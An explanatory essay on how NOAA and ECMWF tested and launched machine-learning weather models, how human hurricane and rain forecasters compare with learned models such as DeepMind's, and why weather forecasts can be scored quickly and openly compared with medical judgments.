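NOAA launched its first operational learned models in December 2025. AIGFS makes a single global forecast, and AIGEFS is an ensemble of 31 runs. HGEFS combines those 31 runs with another 31 from the Global Ensemble Forecast System (GEFS), NOAA's physics-based ensemble. Two months before the launch, *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) summarised NOAA's evaluations of all three systems. NOAA's *Change Log* lists demonstrations of two forerunners from May 2025.

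NOAA's Rapid Refresh Forecast System (RRFS) is a useful comparison because it is new but physics-based. It covers North America with grid points 3 km apart and updates every hour. The National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-48* (2026) sets out the launch plan, and NOAA (2026) announced the system's debut.

| | AIFS | AIGFS, AIGEFS, HGEFS | RRFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Learned | Learned, with physics-based runs in HGEFS | Physics-based |
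| First went live | 25 February 2025 | 17 December 2025 | 3 November 2026 |
| Earlier versions in real time | From October 2023 | Forerunners from May 2025 | – |
| Public test before the switch | Four weeks, for version 2 | Uncertain, perhaps eight days | Twelve weeks |
| Older physics-based models | Kept running | Kept running | Four retired the same day |

AIFS had by far the longest trial, but its first operational version still had a fault. Moldovan and colleagues report that version 1.1 replaced it six months later to correct a problem with rain and snow forecasts. This may be because the trial mostly tested an earlier version. ECMWF ran version 0.2.1 until it launched 1.0.0, the first operational version. Sixteen months of experience with one network is only indirect evidence about its successor, because retraining can change the network's behaviour in unintended ways.

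NOAA launched its models with a known fault. AIGFS was better than the GFS at predicting the tracks of tropical cyclones five to six days ahead in the North Atlantic and the north-western Pacific, but somewhat worse at predicting their intensity. HGEFS outperformed both of the ensembles it combines on all the main atmospheric quantities, but it was also worse than GEFS on cyclone intensity. Intensity matters a great deal to people deciding whether to evacuate, so the fault would have been a strong reason not to replace the GFS, but it was a weaker reason not to add AIGFS as a second opinion. The timing also helped, at least in the Atlantic, where the hurricane season had just ended. Version 1.1, which NOAA says improves its intensity forecasts, arrived the following July, before the season's usual peak.

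People outside NOAA may have had only eight days to test AIGFS before its launch. AI CERTS's *NOAA's AI Weather Models Redefine Global Forecasting* gives 9 December as the start of a public evaluation window, but it is a company blog post and cites no source for the date. NOAA's *AI GFS Products* (2025), an inventory of the model's files marked as updated on 8 December, fits that date but doesn't confirm it. Eight days would be enough for users to check that they could read the files, but far too little to compare accuracy.

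In June 2025 the National Weather Service planned to launch the RRFS in early 2026. The date later slipped to 31 August, then to 6 October, and the system went live on 3 November. The public parallel feed began around 11 August, so the delays after 31 August gave users about twelve weeks with it before launch instead of less than three. But the feed covered only late summer and autumn, so users had not seen how the system handles a winter storm.

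### Did learned models get lighter scrutiny?

NOAA's record gives some reason to think so. The National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-68* (2026) announced AIGFS version 1.1 at 19:20 UTC on 27 July, and the change took effect with that day's 12:00 run. The upgrade included a new loss function and further training, so the model's forecasts of storms and rainfall would look different. Anyone who had learned to correct for the old version's underestimates of cyclone strength got no warning that the correction might now be wrong. The notice does not mention a parallel feed.

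Major upgrades to the physics-based GFS had much longer trials. Besides testing version 15 on the three years of past weather, NOAA began running it in real time beside the old version on 1 April 2018 and was still preparing for the switch a year later. The National Weather Service said the trials of version 16 covered part of the 2018 hurricane season and the whole period from May 2019 to the 2021 upgrade notice. Even a 2022 upgrade to a model of airborne particles had a 30-day test in which the National Weather Service made the real-time output public.

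NOAA was also slow to publish running scores for its learned models. The National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-60* (2026) announced public verification pages for AIGFS and the two ensembles on 17 June 2026, six months after the launch. Shi, Bentley and colleagues (2026) presented the verification system behind these pages, which includes separate plots for rain. By contrast, the National Weather Service had planned to open such a page for the RRFS on the day that system launched.

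Some of this has little to do with machine learning. The National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-57* (2026) announced a change to the physics-based GEFS on 15 June 2026, also a few hours after the time of the first run it affected. That change was a bug fix, which is not closely comparable to retraining a network, but it shows that NOAA sometimes gives same-day notice for physics-based models too. NOAA had published evaluations of AIGFS and the ensembles before the launch, including the unfavorable results for cyclones. The late verification pages made it harder for outsiders to follow the models' performance, but they are not evidence that NOAA had tested too little.

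ECMWF's learned models got a public test as long as the minimum for a physics-based upgrade. But the scorecards ECMWF published for AIFS version 2 cover only one season, January to March 2026, while the 2018 procedure called for typically at least two. ECMWF may well have tested other seasons internally. A learned model can rerun a whole year in little more than a day, so publishing those results too would take little extra work.

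A lower bar is also easier to defend when the new model runs beside the older one, as DWD's AICON does. National Weather Service spokesperson Erica Grow Cei told CBS News that the learned models supplement the physics-based ones and are not meant to replace them, TechSpot reports. By contrast, four older systems stopped the day the RRFS went live, so users faced a greater risk if it performed poorly.

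This argument gets weaker as forecasters come to rely on the new models, and NOAA now describes those models more confidently. In October 2025, Wang and colleagues called AIGEFS comparable to GEFS. NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification* page now credits AIGEFS with an extra day of skill, though the two statements may rest on different scores or periods. To retire GEFS, NOAA would need much stronger evidence than it needed to run AIGEFS beside it.

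NOAA probably gave outsiders less time and less information for its learned models than for major upgrades of its physics-based ones. The same can't be said of ECMWF, so using learned models doesn't have to mean less public scrutiny.

### Safeguards around the switch

Some faults will appear only after the switch, however long the trial, so weather services try to limit the damage a bad model could do.

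As a safeguard, NOAA avoids switching systems when forecasts matter most. It can declare a critical weather day, or a milder state called enhanced caution, during which it holds back changes. Under the RRFS notice, the launch would move to the next suitable weekday if the planned date fell on such a day or if other significant weather was happening or expected.

The gap between days of dangerous weather can be short, as the AIGFS launch shows. NOAA's *Critical Weather Day Has Been Declared* (2025) covers 10 to 13 December, when catastrophic flooding was possible in the Pacific Northwest. The AIGFS models went live on 17 December. The next day, because of wildfires on the Plains, *Enhanced Caution Has Been Declared* (2025) told NOAA staff to "pause all operational changes" unless managers approved them.

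The rule leaves room for judgement about what counts as significant. The RRFS went live on 3 November 2026, a day after record rain in Melbourne, Florida. Gerard (2026) reported the deaths and the retirement of the old models in the same post, *Incredible rainfall causes flash flooding that leaves 2 dead in Florida*.

Another safeguard is to keep the old model running. This used to take a lot of computing power, because two physics-based models each need a large share of a supercomputer. It takes much less when the new model is learned. A 16-day AIGFS forecast uses about 0.3% of the computing resources of the GFS. NOAA saves little by switching the GFS off, and it needs the GFS's analyses anyway.

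A retained physics-based model protects only against faults in the network. If the analysis is wrong, both models start from the same bad data. An older version of a learned model may be an even worse fallback. After ECMWF's joint upgrade in May 2026, going back to the old AIFS ENS alone would have meant running it on analyses known to make its forecasts worse. To go back safely, ECMWF would probably have had to restore the old IFS as well.

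Weather services also publish the faults they know about. When the National Weather Service announced version 15.1 of the GFS, it warned that the model sometimes predicted too much snow and that its forecasts became too cold at longer lead times. ECMWF keeps lists of known issues for both the IFS and AIFS, and NOAA mentioned the loss of skill in cyclone intensity when it announced the launch of AIGFS. With that information, a forecaster can take a hurricane's track from AIGFS and its intensity from another model. This works only if the fault has already been found and the forecaster remembers it when a storm is approaching.

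## What do human forecasters add once models outperform them?

Forecasters often take a hurricane's track from one model and its strength from another. They also correct known model faults, decide whether to issue a warning, and explain the danger to emergency managers. These tasks make up human oversight in weather forecasting. Weather services can measure part of this oversight because they keep both the model's guidance and the forecast a person issued after seeing it. Scoring both against what actually happened shows whether the person improved on the model.

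Choosing between models is difficult because the best one can change within a day. McGovern's *Building Trust in AI models for Extreme Weather* compares forecasts of where Hurricane Ida would hit Louisiana in August 2021 from ECMWF's physics-based model and the learned model Pangu-Weather, which researchers ran on this storm years afterwards. In runs starting from conditions about 40 hours before landfall, the physics-based model was off by 133 km and Pangu-Weather by 73 km. In runs starting a day later, the physics-based model was off by 8 km and Pangu-Weather by 79 km. A forecaster choosing between the models can't know these errors until the storm arrives.

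### Gains over physics-based models

Some of the most detailed measurements come from the Weather Prediction Center (WPC), the NOAA office that forecasts rain and temperature for the whole United States. Novak, Bailey and colleagues (2014), in *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, scored its forecasters against the models they used. For rain, they used the threat score:

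$$\text{threat score} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses} + \text{false alarms}}$$

Over about two decades, the forecasters scored 20–40% higher than NOAA's two main models on next-day forecasts of at least an inch (25 mm) of rain in a day. From 2008 to 2012, they scored 5–15% higher than ECMWF's model.

Part of this gain may come from timing, since the forecasters finished three to seven hours after the model output arrived. The temperature results are harder to explain by timing. The WPC compared its forecasts of daily highs with those from Model Output Statistics (MOS), which uses past errors to turn model output into local forecasts. The forecasters' errors were 4–5% smaller than those of a MOS forecast that came out four hours after theirs. Their small changes to MOS reduced the error by about 5%, while changes of at least 8 °F (4.4 °C) reduced it by about 15%.

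However, the forecasters did not beat the best automated forecasts. One automated system combined many model runs and corrected their systematic errors. In 2012 its rain forecasts were statistically indistinguishable from the forecasters', even for three inches in a day. For high temperatures five to seven days ahead, a corrected version of ECMWF's ensemble was significantly more accurate than the forecasters. Much of what people had added to a single model's output was therefore correction that software could also do. The study measures only the accuracy of two kinds of forecast, and its comparison with corrected ensembles uses at most two years of data. But WPC staff wrote it, and they had no obvious reason to understate their forecasters' skill.

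### Hurricane tracks in 2025 and 2026

The National Hurricane Center (NHC), also part of NOAA, issues an official forecast every six hours for each storm in its area, predicting the storm's position and maximum wind up to five days ahead. After the season, NHC compares these forecasts with a reconstruction of each storm's path.

In 2024, the last season before NHC began using learned models in its operations, its Atlantic track forecasts were the most accurate on record at every range (Cangialosi and Martinez, 2025, *Forecast Verification Report 2024 Hurricane Season*). In 2025, Google DeepMind's learned model was more accurate than NHC's forecasts at most ranges. The table shows average track errors in nautical miles (1.85 km each) from *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026).

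| Hours ahead | Atlantic: NHC | Atlantic: DeepMind | Forecasts | Eastern Pacific: NHC | Eastern Pacific: DeepMind | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 193 | 18.0 | 18.3 | 180 |
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 170 | 27.3 | 27.5 | 157 |
| 36 | 41.9 | 34.8 | 155 | 35.2 | 34.5 | 135 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 135 | 41.1 | 38.7 | 116 |
| 60 | 62.2 | 50.8 | 117 | 46.7 | 42.0 | 99 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 103 | 52.6 | 45.3 | 87 |
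| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 78 | 77.8 | 56.7 | 66 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 59 | 111.9 | 87.3 | 49 |

In the Atlantic, DeepMind's errors were 15–18% smaller than NHC's from one to three days ahead, but its lead disappeared by day five. In the eastern Pacific, the two were about equal for the first day and a half, and DeepMind's errors were 22–27% smaller at four and five days. NHC calls the Atlantic lead slight, perhaps because it plots skill relative to a simple statistical baseline. On that scale, NHC's three-day forecasts score 72% and DeepMind's score 77%.

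The comparison covers the same occasions for the forecasters and DeepMind's model, and includes only guidance that forecasters could have had before their deadline. On average, they would have done better at most lead times by copying the model's track forecast. But the model had no operational record when the season began, so forecasters had good reason not to rely on it alone. Its good results in 2025 don't show that they used it badly.

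The 2026 season is a better test of the forecasters, because they had seen the previous year's results. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports preliminary figures up to 6 September from James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief. DeepMind again had smaller track errors than the official forecast at most ranges, by as much as 30% at five days. The figures include no Atlantic hurricanes, because the season's only one formed in October, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) and news reports of the storm. The eastern Pacific had ten hurricanes over the whole season, according to *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over* (Commander, 2026).

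Forecasts for the same storm tend to have similar errors, and the 2025 Atlantic comparison covers only about eleven storms, so the small difference at five days could easily be luck. Luck is a much less likely explanation for a lead that appeared in two oceans and continued into a second season.

### Where forecasters kept their advantage

The forecasters did better on intensity, the storm's maximum wind. In the eastern Pacific in 2025, their errors were smaller than DeepMind's at every forecast range, for example 10.1 knots against 12.8 at 60 hours. In the Atlantic, the errors were similar.

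NHC's forecasters were also better than the models at predicting rapid intensification, a rise in wind speed of at least 30 knots (35 mph) in 24 hours. This is among the most dangerous things a hurricane can do near land. For storms that intensified rapidly from 2023 to 2025, official forecasts caught more cases than any real-time model in NHC's comparison and had a higher threat score, which also penalises false alarms.

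Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025, is the best example of what human forecasters still add. *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* (Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin, 2025) reports that the National Hurricane Center (NHC) forecast a category 5 landfall almost three days ahead, when the storm was still category 1. NHC's intensity forecasts beat every model at nearly every lead time. According to NOAA, however, DeepMind's model matched or slightly beat the official forecast of Melissa's track. Cangialosi and colleagues say that better regional hurricane models and the new AI ensembles gave forecasters the confidence to predict such rapid strengthening.

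Software may be catching up with human forecasters on intensity too. In Franklin's 2026 figures, the best intensity forecasts came from HCCA, an automated system that combines several models and corrects their biases as the season goes on. DeepMind's model was about as accurate as the official forecast.

ECMWF is automating another correction that forecasters used to make themselves. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that ECMWF's learned model predicted hurricane tracks very well in 2025 but had no skill on intensity. In August 2026 ECMWF introduced a correction that cut the intensity error to a third in tests on 2025 storms. The article notes that the correction applies only to the single forecast, so anyone using the learned ensemble still has to remember that its hurricanes are too weak.

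### Hurricane Isaias

Isaias crossed the Gulf in early October 2026. The physics-based models favoured a slower, weaker storm heading for Louisiana or Mississippi, while the learned models favoured a faster, stronger one heading for Alabama or the Florida Panhandle.

According to a short account by the news site EconoTimes, *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026), the forecasters moved the official track east at 11 a.m. on 7 October but kept it west of both DeepMind's and HCCA's. They also issued coastal watches because some of the eastern guidance showed a stronger, faster storm. By 11 p.m. they were issuing warnings and still giving DeepMind and HCCA more weight than other guidance. Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida, at about 9:30 p.m. on 9 October, with winds of 105 mph.

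DeepMind predicted the time of Isaias's landfall to within a few hours three days ahead, and its predicted location was the closest. The physics-based ensembles from ECMWF and NOAA were too far west and at least a day late, while the learned ensembles from the same two organisations had much better tracks. Lowry's *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026) reports these preliminary results from HurriLab, a weather technology company whose founder, Wallace Hogsett, previously led NHC's adoption of AI models. NHC director Michael Brennan told NPR that NHC's blended forecast predicted the storm's strength better than DeepMind did (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*).

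The forecasters were slower than DeepMind to find the right track, but they still issued the watches. Forecasters deciding on a watch have to weigh the harm a storm could do on a less likely path, so a watch can be right even if the official track is somewhat wrong. A fixed rule applied to DeepMind's ensemble might have produced the same watches, perhaps earlier, but one storm is not enough evidence to tell.

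NHC also deliberately shifts its forecast track gradually. Models can swing back and forth every six or twelve hours, and officials planning an evacuation need a forecast they can act on. Lowry writes that NHC accepts some loss of accuracy in exchange for this stability. During Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had much smaller track errors than the official forecast, but its predictions at first jumped around far more.

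Gradual changes don't always make forecasts worse. Suppose forecasters move the official landfall point $o$ halfway towards the latest guidance $g$ each time:

$$o_t = o_{t-1} + \tfrac{1}{2}(g_t - o_{t-1})$$

Suppose each official forecast moves the storm's predicted position halfway from the previous official forecast to the new guidance. If the guidance scatters at random around the right place with a typical error of 60 km, this reduces the typical error to about 35 km. But if the guidance moves 30 km east with every run because it is getting closer to the truth, the official forecast ends up 30 km behind it. Software can apply the same formula, so a forecaster improves on it only by recognising which shifts are real. The track errors of 2025 and 2026 don't suggest that forecasters could do this well enough to beat DeepMind.

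### Snellman's warning

Good guidance may also change how forecasters work. Leonard Snellman, head of scientific services in the National Weather Service's Western Region, raised this concern in *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance* (1977). He described forecasters who accepted the guidance, put it into words and went home without using their own knowledge, a practice he called "meteorological cancer".

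Snellman thought the incentives encouraged forecasters to accept the model guidance. Those who departed from it were usually criticised when they were wrong but seldom praised when they were right. He also doubted that people who normally accepted the guidance could take over in a crisis, and compared them to athletes who never practise before a big game.

His evidence was limited. Chicago's forecasts had become slightly less accurate over six years before improving again, but he acknowledged that this could have other explanations. A programme in his region gave stronger support. Each week from December 1975, it used the Brier score to calculate how much each office had improved on the automated rain probabilities, and ranked the offices. That winter the forecasters issued the region's best rain probabilities so far, and for the later forecast periods they improved on the automated probabilities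 by more than ever before.

The evidence comes from a single winter with no comparison group, and the region published the paper partly to promote the programme. The quick improvement also suggests that the forecasters had been making too little effort rather than that they had lost their skill, which would probably take longer to recover.

Later results do not settle whether forecasters are losing skill. Novak and colleagues found that the advantage of the WPC's temperature forecasters over the guidance shrank over 30 years, but had begun to grow again in the most recent years. For rain, WPC forecasters' advantage over ECMWF's model nearly doubled between 2008 and 2012. A shrinking advantage could also mean only that the guidance got better. To detect lost skill, researchers would have to test how well forecasters do when the guidance is missing or wrong. The same problem arises for clinicians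 who use diagnostic software.

### How forecasters come to trust a learned model

Forecasters can also trust a model too little, and those who ignore the best model make worse forecasts. Wirz, Demuth and colleagues interviewed 29 forecasters between October 2021 and July 2023 for *National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters' Perceptions of AI/ML and Its Use*. They report that the forecasters were strongly committed to using whatever tools would give the public the best forecasts, and that their views of AI changed during the study. But the interviews ended before any weather service had made a learned global model operational, and they covered forecasters' opinions of such tools without measuring how well they used them.

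Some meteorologists are uneasy about relying on a model they can't explain. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told NPR that he likes to know why a forecast is right, but he doesn't know why when it comes from DeepMind's model. Without an explanation, forecasters have to rely more on the model's record. That record can go out of date quickly, because developers can update learned models within months or even weeks.

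Forecasters also want to see how a model handles weather they recognise. Moldovan and colleagues give this as a reason for publishing case studies of AIFS alongside its scores. In one case, AIFS predicted the record snowfall on the US Gulf Coast in January 2025 ten days ahead, earlier than ECMWF's physics-based model. This is impressive because the training data contained nothing closely similar. But the developers chose the example, so it is little evidence of how often the model gets such events right.

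DWD's trial of AICON with its forecasters was similarly meant to build trust in the new kind of model and to collect feedback for its developers, according to Göcke and colleagues. This is a sensible way to train staff, but it is less convincing as a neutral test of whether they should trust the model.

The National Hurricane Center (NHC) tested AI models with its partners before using them for any operational decision, and forecasters brought the models into their work as they gained experience during the 2025 season. Hogsett, then NHC's science officer, describes this in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*. Testing first was safer because forecasters had evidence of the models' accuracy before they got used to relying on them.

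### Does human review still improve forecasts?

If the aim is only to minimise average error, forecasters should probably leave the best guidance for routine variables alone most of the time. The WPC's forecasters had lost their advantage over the best automated forecasts by 2012, and the NHC's track forecasts fell behind DeepMind's in 2025.

The case for human review rests on the few occasions when a forecaster can greatly improve on the model. *The Possible Future Role of Humans in Weather Forecasting*, an essay from the US National Severe Storms Laboratory, estimates that a forecaster can make a big difference to perhaps 14 of the 730 temperature forecasts for a place each year. It describes changing the model's guidance by a degree or two as a waste of time.

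Average scores can hide the value of those 14 forecasts. Suppose a forecaster removes 10 °F of error from each of them, but adds 0.3 °F on average to the other 716 by making needless changes. In degrees Fahrenheit, the effect on the average error over the year is

$$\frac{716 \times 0.3 - 14 \times 10}{730} \approx +0.1\ \text{°F}$$

By this measure the forecaster made the forecasts worse, even though one of the 14 corrections might have warned farmers of a killing frost. The best policy would be to keep the large corrections and stop making the small ones. The WPC's results support this, since its forecasters improved on MOS most when they made large changes. But MOS was not the best automated guidance, and the same skill may not carry over to learned models, which may fail in unfamiliar ways.

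Accountability is a separate reason to keep people in charge of warnings. A public agency should answer for a warning that sends people from their homes. NHC publishes a target for its two-day Atlantic track error, and in 2025 it narrowly missed the target of 52 nautical miles with an error of 53.4. Brennan answered NPR's questions about Isaias, while Google did not respond. But NHC's forecasters could take responsibility for a warning without changing the model's track, so accountability doesn't justify letting them edit every number.

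Weather services could test most of these claims. They could choose an automated blend of models before the season starts and score the official forecasts against it, which would be fairer to forecasters than comparing them with whichever model turns out to be best. They could also record every large departure from the blend, with the forecaster's reason, and check how often these departures helped. This would not take long for temperature, but it would take much longer for hurricanes. The WPC's forecasters could edit temperatures at 448 locations, and 14 opportunities at each would give about 6,000 cases a year, though many would come from the same weather systems.

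A weather service could measure what forecasters add to warnings by having software produce unpublished warnings from the same guidance, then comparing them with the forecasters' warnings for misses, false alarms and notice given. If the software did as well in dangerous cases, the argument from rare failures would be much weaker. To test Snellman's concern, the service could have forecasters work through past storms with errors deliberately added to some of the guidance. If those who rely most on automated guidance became worse at noticing the errors over several years, that would be good evidence that they were losing skill.

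## Why can weather forecasts be checked so quickly and so often?

Weather services can compare models with one another, and forecasters with models, because the weather keeps supplying outcomes to score them against. Seven conditions make this possible, and few other fields meet all of them:

- Outcomes arrive within hours or days.
- There are thousands of new cases every day.
- Instruments measure the outcome.
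- Every forecast gets an outcome, whether or not anyone acted on it.
- The forecast does not change the weather.
- The weather does not adapt to the test.
- Countries share their observations, so outsiders can recalculate the scores.

### How many forecasts does a fair test need?

Quick feedback matters because models change. A service can score a ten-day forecast ten days after issuing it, so it can find and correct a fault while the model is still in use. ECMWF replaced the first operational version of AIFS after six months. If each forecast had taken five years to score, the results would have applied to a model that was no longer in use.

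The number of cases matters most for probabilities. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain isn't wrong if the day stays dry. The only way to check calibration is to collect many such forecasts and count how often it rained. Luck affects the count, and for $n$ independent forecasts of probability $p$, the typical size of its effect on the observed frequency is the standard error:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

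For 100 forecasts of 70%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.21/100} = 0.046$, or 4.6 percentage points, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster could easily see rain on as few as 61 or as many as 79 of those days. Reducing the standard error to 1 point takes $0.21/0.01^2 = 2{,}100$ forecasts. If forecasters gave a 70% chance every tenth day, they would need more than 57 years to make that many for one town, but only about a month if they covered 734 towns at the same rate.

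In *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, Bickel, Floehr and Kim scored almost 13 million rain forecasts for 734 US weather stations from November 2008 to October 2010. The forecasts came from the National Weather Service and two companies, The Weather Channel and CustomWeather. In the colder half of the year, the National Weather Service's next-day forecasts gave an average probability of 20.1%, and rain or snow fell on 21.8% of occasions. Its forecasts for three days ahead gave an average probability of only 16.8%, while the observed frequency was still 21.8%.

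If the roughly 220,000 forecasts at each range were all independent, the standard error would be less than 0.1 points. They are not independent, because one storm can determine the outcome at many stations. But even if only one forecast in a hundred counted as independent, the standard error would be about 0.9 points. Chance could then explain the next-day gap of 1.7 points, but almost certainly not the three-day gap of 5 points.

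Some of that gap may come from the scoring instead of the forecasts. The National Weather Service did not display probabilities of 0% and usually left out 10% as well, so Bickel and colleagues counted every missing probability as 0%. They also had to ask each provider which hours its forecasts covered. CustomWeather's covered a whole day and the others' only twelve hours, so the event CustomWeather was predicting happened about 31% of the time, compared with 22% for the others. Because of this difference, they compared skill relative to the long-term frequency. A rain gauge can show whether it rained without relying on anyone's opinion, but somebody still has to decide what counts as rain and which hours to include.

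### Outcomes that don't depend on the forecast

A rain gauge records the outcome even when nobody has acted on the forecast. Doctors often learn the outcome only for patients they were already worried about. Christensen-Szalanski's *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment* reports that physicians were more likely to order a chest X-ray for patients they thought more likely to have pneumonia. This is sensible medicine, but it leaves the record less complete for patients they thought were at low risk.

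Suppose a doctor sees 200 patients with a cough, suspects pneumonia in 20 and sends only those 20 for an X-ray. Three of them have pneumonia, and so do two of the other 180, who recover at home or see someone else. The doctor's records include only the three cases found by X-ray, so the doctor's detection rate appears to be 100%, when it is actually three out of five, or 60%. A weather service that made 200 forecasts would not have this problem, because it would have an outcome for all of them.

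Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, borrow an example from the psychologist Hillel Einhorn. A busy waiter guesses which customers will tip badly, gives them worse service and receives the bad tips he expected. He could be wrong about all of them and not find out. Wright and colleagues point out that weather forecasters don't face this problem, because nobody can make the predicted rain more or less likely.

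Researchers can also test a new model on past weather, because forecasts don't affect the weather. They can run it on data from 2022, for example, and compare its forecasts with what happened. The same kind of test is much harder to interpret with hospital records, because doctors were acting on their own predictions at the time, and their decisions may have affected what happened to patients.

Testing a forecasting model also doesn't change the weather. A storm develops the same way during a parallel run as after the launch, whereas fraudsters change their methods when a bank improves its checks, and some AI systems can recognise that they are being tested. Because forecasts are tested on weather that hasn't happened yet, developers can't fit their models to it as they can to a popular test set.

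### Rain forecasters and physicians

Weather forecasters became a standard example of good calibration because they had spent years stating probabilities and then finding out what happened. The National Weather Service began issuing rain probabilities to the public nationwide in 1965. *Probability Forecasting in Meteorology* (1984) describes meteorology as the only field with very large sets of probability forecasts evaluated in detail. Murphy and Winkler concluded in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977) that US forecasters could give reliable probabilities for both rain and temperature.

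The Weather Bureau collected figures from across the country between April 1967 and March 1968. Stated probabilities of rain differed from observed frequencies by an average of 3 percentage points for the first period after each forecast and 5 points for the third. Eight Bureau forecasters in Salt Lake City had done less well in 1951, giving rain probabilities that were too high over most of the range.

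Murphy thought that the improvement came partly from growing experience with probabilities. This is plausible, but comparing one city in 1951 with the whole country in 1967 can't separate the effect of experience from that of better guidance.

Physicians did much worse than weather forecasters on a similar task. In *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting*, first published in 1981, Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead (2009) found that physicians at an outpatient clinic overestimated the probability that patients had pneumonia. The Behavioral Scientist's blog post *Who's more accurate* quotes figures from the book *Risk Intelligence* that appear to come from this study. When the physicians put the probability at 90%, only about 15% of the patients had pneumonia, whereas it rained almost 90% of the time when weather forecasters gave a 90% chance of rain.

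Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead found that the physicians responded to differences in how informative each symptom was, and that they appeared to take proper account of how common pneumonia was. In Brier score terms, their main weakness was probably reliability rather than resolution. A clinic with a record of past estimates and outcomes could correct much of this weakness, but without one, nobody would know that a correction was needed.

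### Did the two groups face different costs?

Physicians may have overestimated the probability of pneumonia to be safe, because a missed case can kill, while a wrong rain forecast usually does little harm.

The costs of error do affect when a doctor should treat. Let $C$ be the harm of treating a healthy patient and $L$ the harm of leaving a sick one untreated. Treatment is better on average when $pL > (1-p)C$, or

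$$p > \frac{C}{C+L}$$

If missing a case of pneumonia is nine times as harmful as treating someone unnecessarily, a doctor should treat any patient whose chance of having it is above 10%. A patient with a 15% chance should therefore be treated, but the doctor should still estimate the chance at 15%, not 90%. Most of the physicians in Christensen-Szalanski's paper seemed to use a threshold of this kind, although it varied a lot between physicians. Someone who has to decide on treatment but never has to write down a probability has little reason to separate how likely the disease is from whether to treat it.

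Forecasters' errors also have unequal consequences. People complain more about getting wet without an umbrella than about carrying one on a dry day, which may be why the Salt Lake City forecasters overstated the chance of rain. By the late 1960s, forecasters were much better calibrated, even though people presumably still minded getting wet more than carrying an umbrella.

Physicians also overestimate probabilities when no patient is at risk. AuntMinnie's *Health practitioners overestimate likelihood of disease, study says* describes a later study that asked practitioners about written cases. Senior physicians put the probability of pneumonia after a positive X-ray at 95%, while the scientific evidence supported 46–65%. For breast cancer after a positive mammogram, they said 50%, against 3–9%. Their estimates were closer to the evidence than those of residents (doctors still in training)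 and nurse practitioners, so experience may have helped somewhat. The result makes it less likely that fear of missing a case fully explains the overestimates, though habits formed with real patients could have carried over to the written cases.

The comparison doesn't prove that feedback made the difference, because forecasters also had computer guidance and stated probabilities as part of their daily work. Visible outcomes are also not enough. Wright and colleagues describe research on blackjack dealers, who see thousands of hands a week but were no better calibrated than other people about how often certain hands come up. The researchers attributed this to dealers having no reason to pay attention. A better test would be to score one group of physicians regularly, leave a similar group unscored and compare their calibration a year later.

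### When can experts trust their intuition?

Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, give a more general account of why experience makes some experts reliable and others merely confident. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgments go wrong, while Klein had studied firefighters and others whose intuition worked well. They expected to disagree but mostly didn't. They concluded that intuition becomes skilled only when the environment is regular enough to contain useful cues and the person can learn those cues through long practice with rapid, clear feedback.

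Routine weather forecasting meets both requirements, unlike long-term political forecasting, where events are too irregular and outcomes take years to arrive. Kahneman and Klein consider medicine fairly regular, which suggests that poor feedback may hinder physicians more than the unpredictability of disease does.

Some feedback is misleading. In the early twentieth century, one physician was known for predicting which patients on a ward would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he gave them the disease. His predictions kept coming true, so more experience could only have made him more confident.

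Kahneman and Klein also found that skill is often limited to particular tasks. Weather forecasters, for example, predict ordinary temperature and rain better than hail. Experts can't reliably tell where their skill ends, so their confidence is poor evidence that a judgment is right.

This account of human judgment also applies to people judging a learned system. DWD's forecasters had good conditions for learning when to trust AICON, at least in ordinary weather, because they could see the next day which model had been right. A committee that reviews a system once and seldom hears what happened afterwards could feel just as confident with much less justification.

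Kahneman and Klein also set conditions for relying on an algorithm, including a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases and a low risk that changing circumstances will make the algorithm obsolete. Even then, they wanted people to keep supervising it, but they warned that operators tend to become less vigilant once an algorithm is in charge, as Snellman worried forecasters would.

### Who keeps the scores?

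Many evaluations of new models come from the organisations that built or chose them, including DWD, ECMWF and NOAA. Outsiders can check these results because weather observations are unusually open. National services exchange core observations free of charge under rules agreed through WMO, and many countries publish their station records.

Bickel and colleagues needed no special access to compare the three providers. They collected forecasts from the providers' public websites at 6 p.m. Eastern time each day and matched them with official station records. In most cases, The Weather Channel's forecasts added no skill to those of the National Weather Service, although its cable channel reached more than 99 million US households.

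They could also see oddities that a company might not advertise. In the colder months, The Weather Channel's average probability of rain or snow rose from 16.6% at seven days ahead to 23.9% at eight, while the observed frequency was about 22% at both ranges. That jump must have come from how the company made its forecasts, since the weather was the same.

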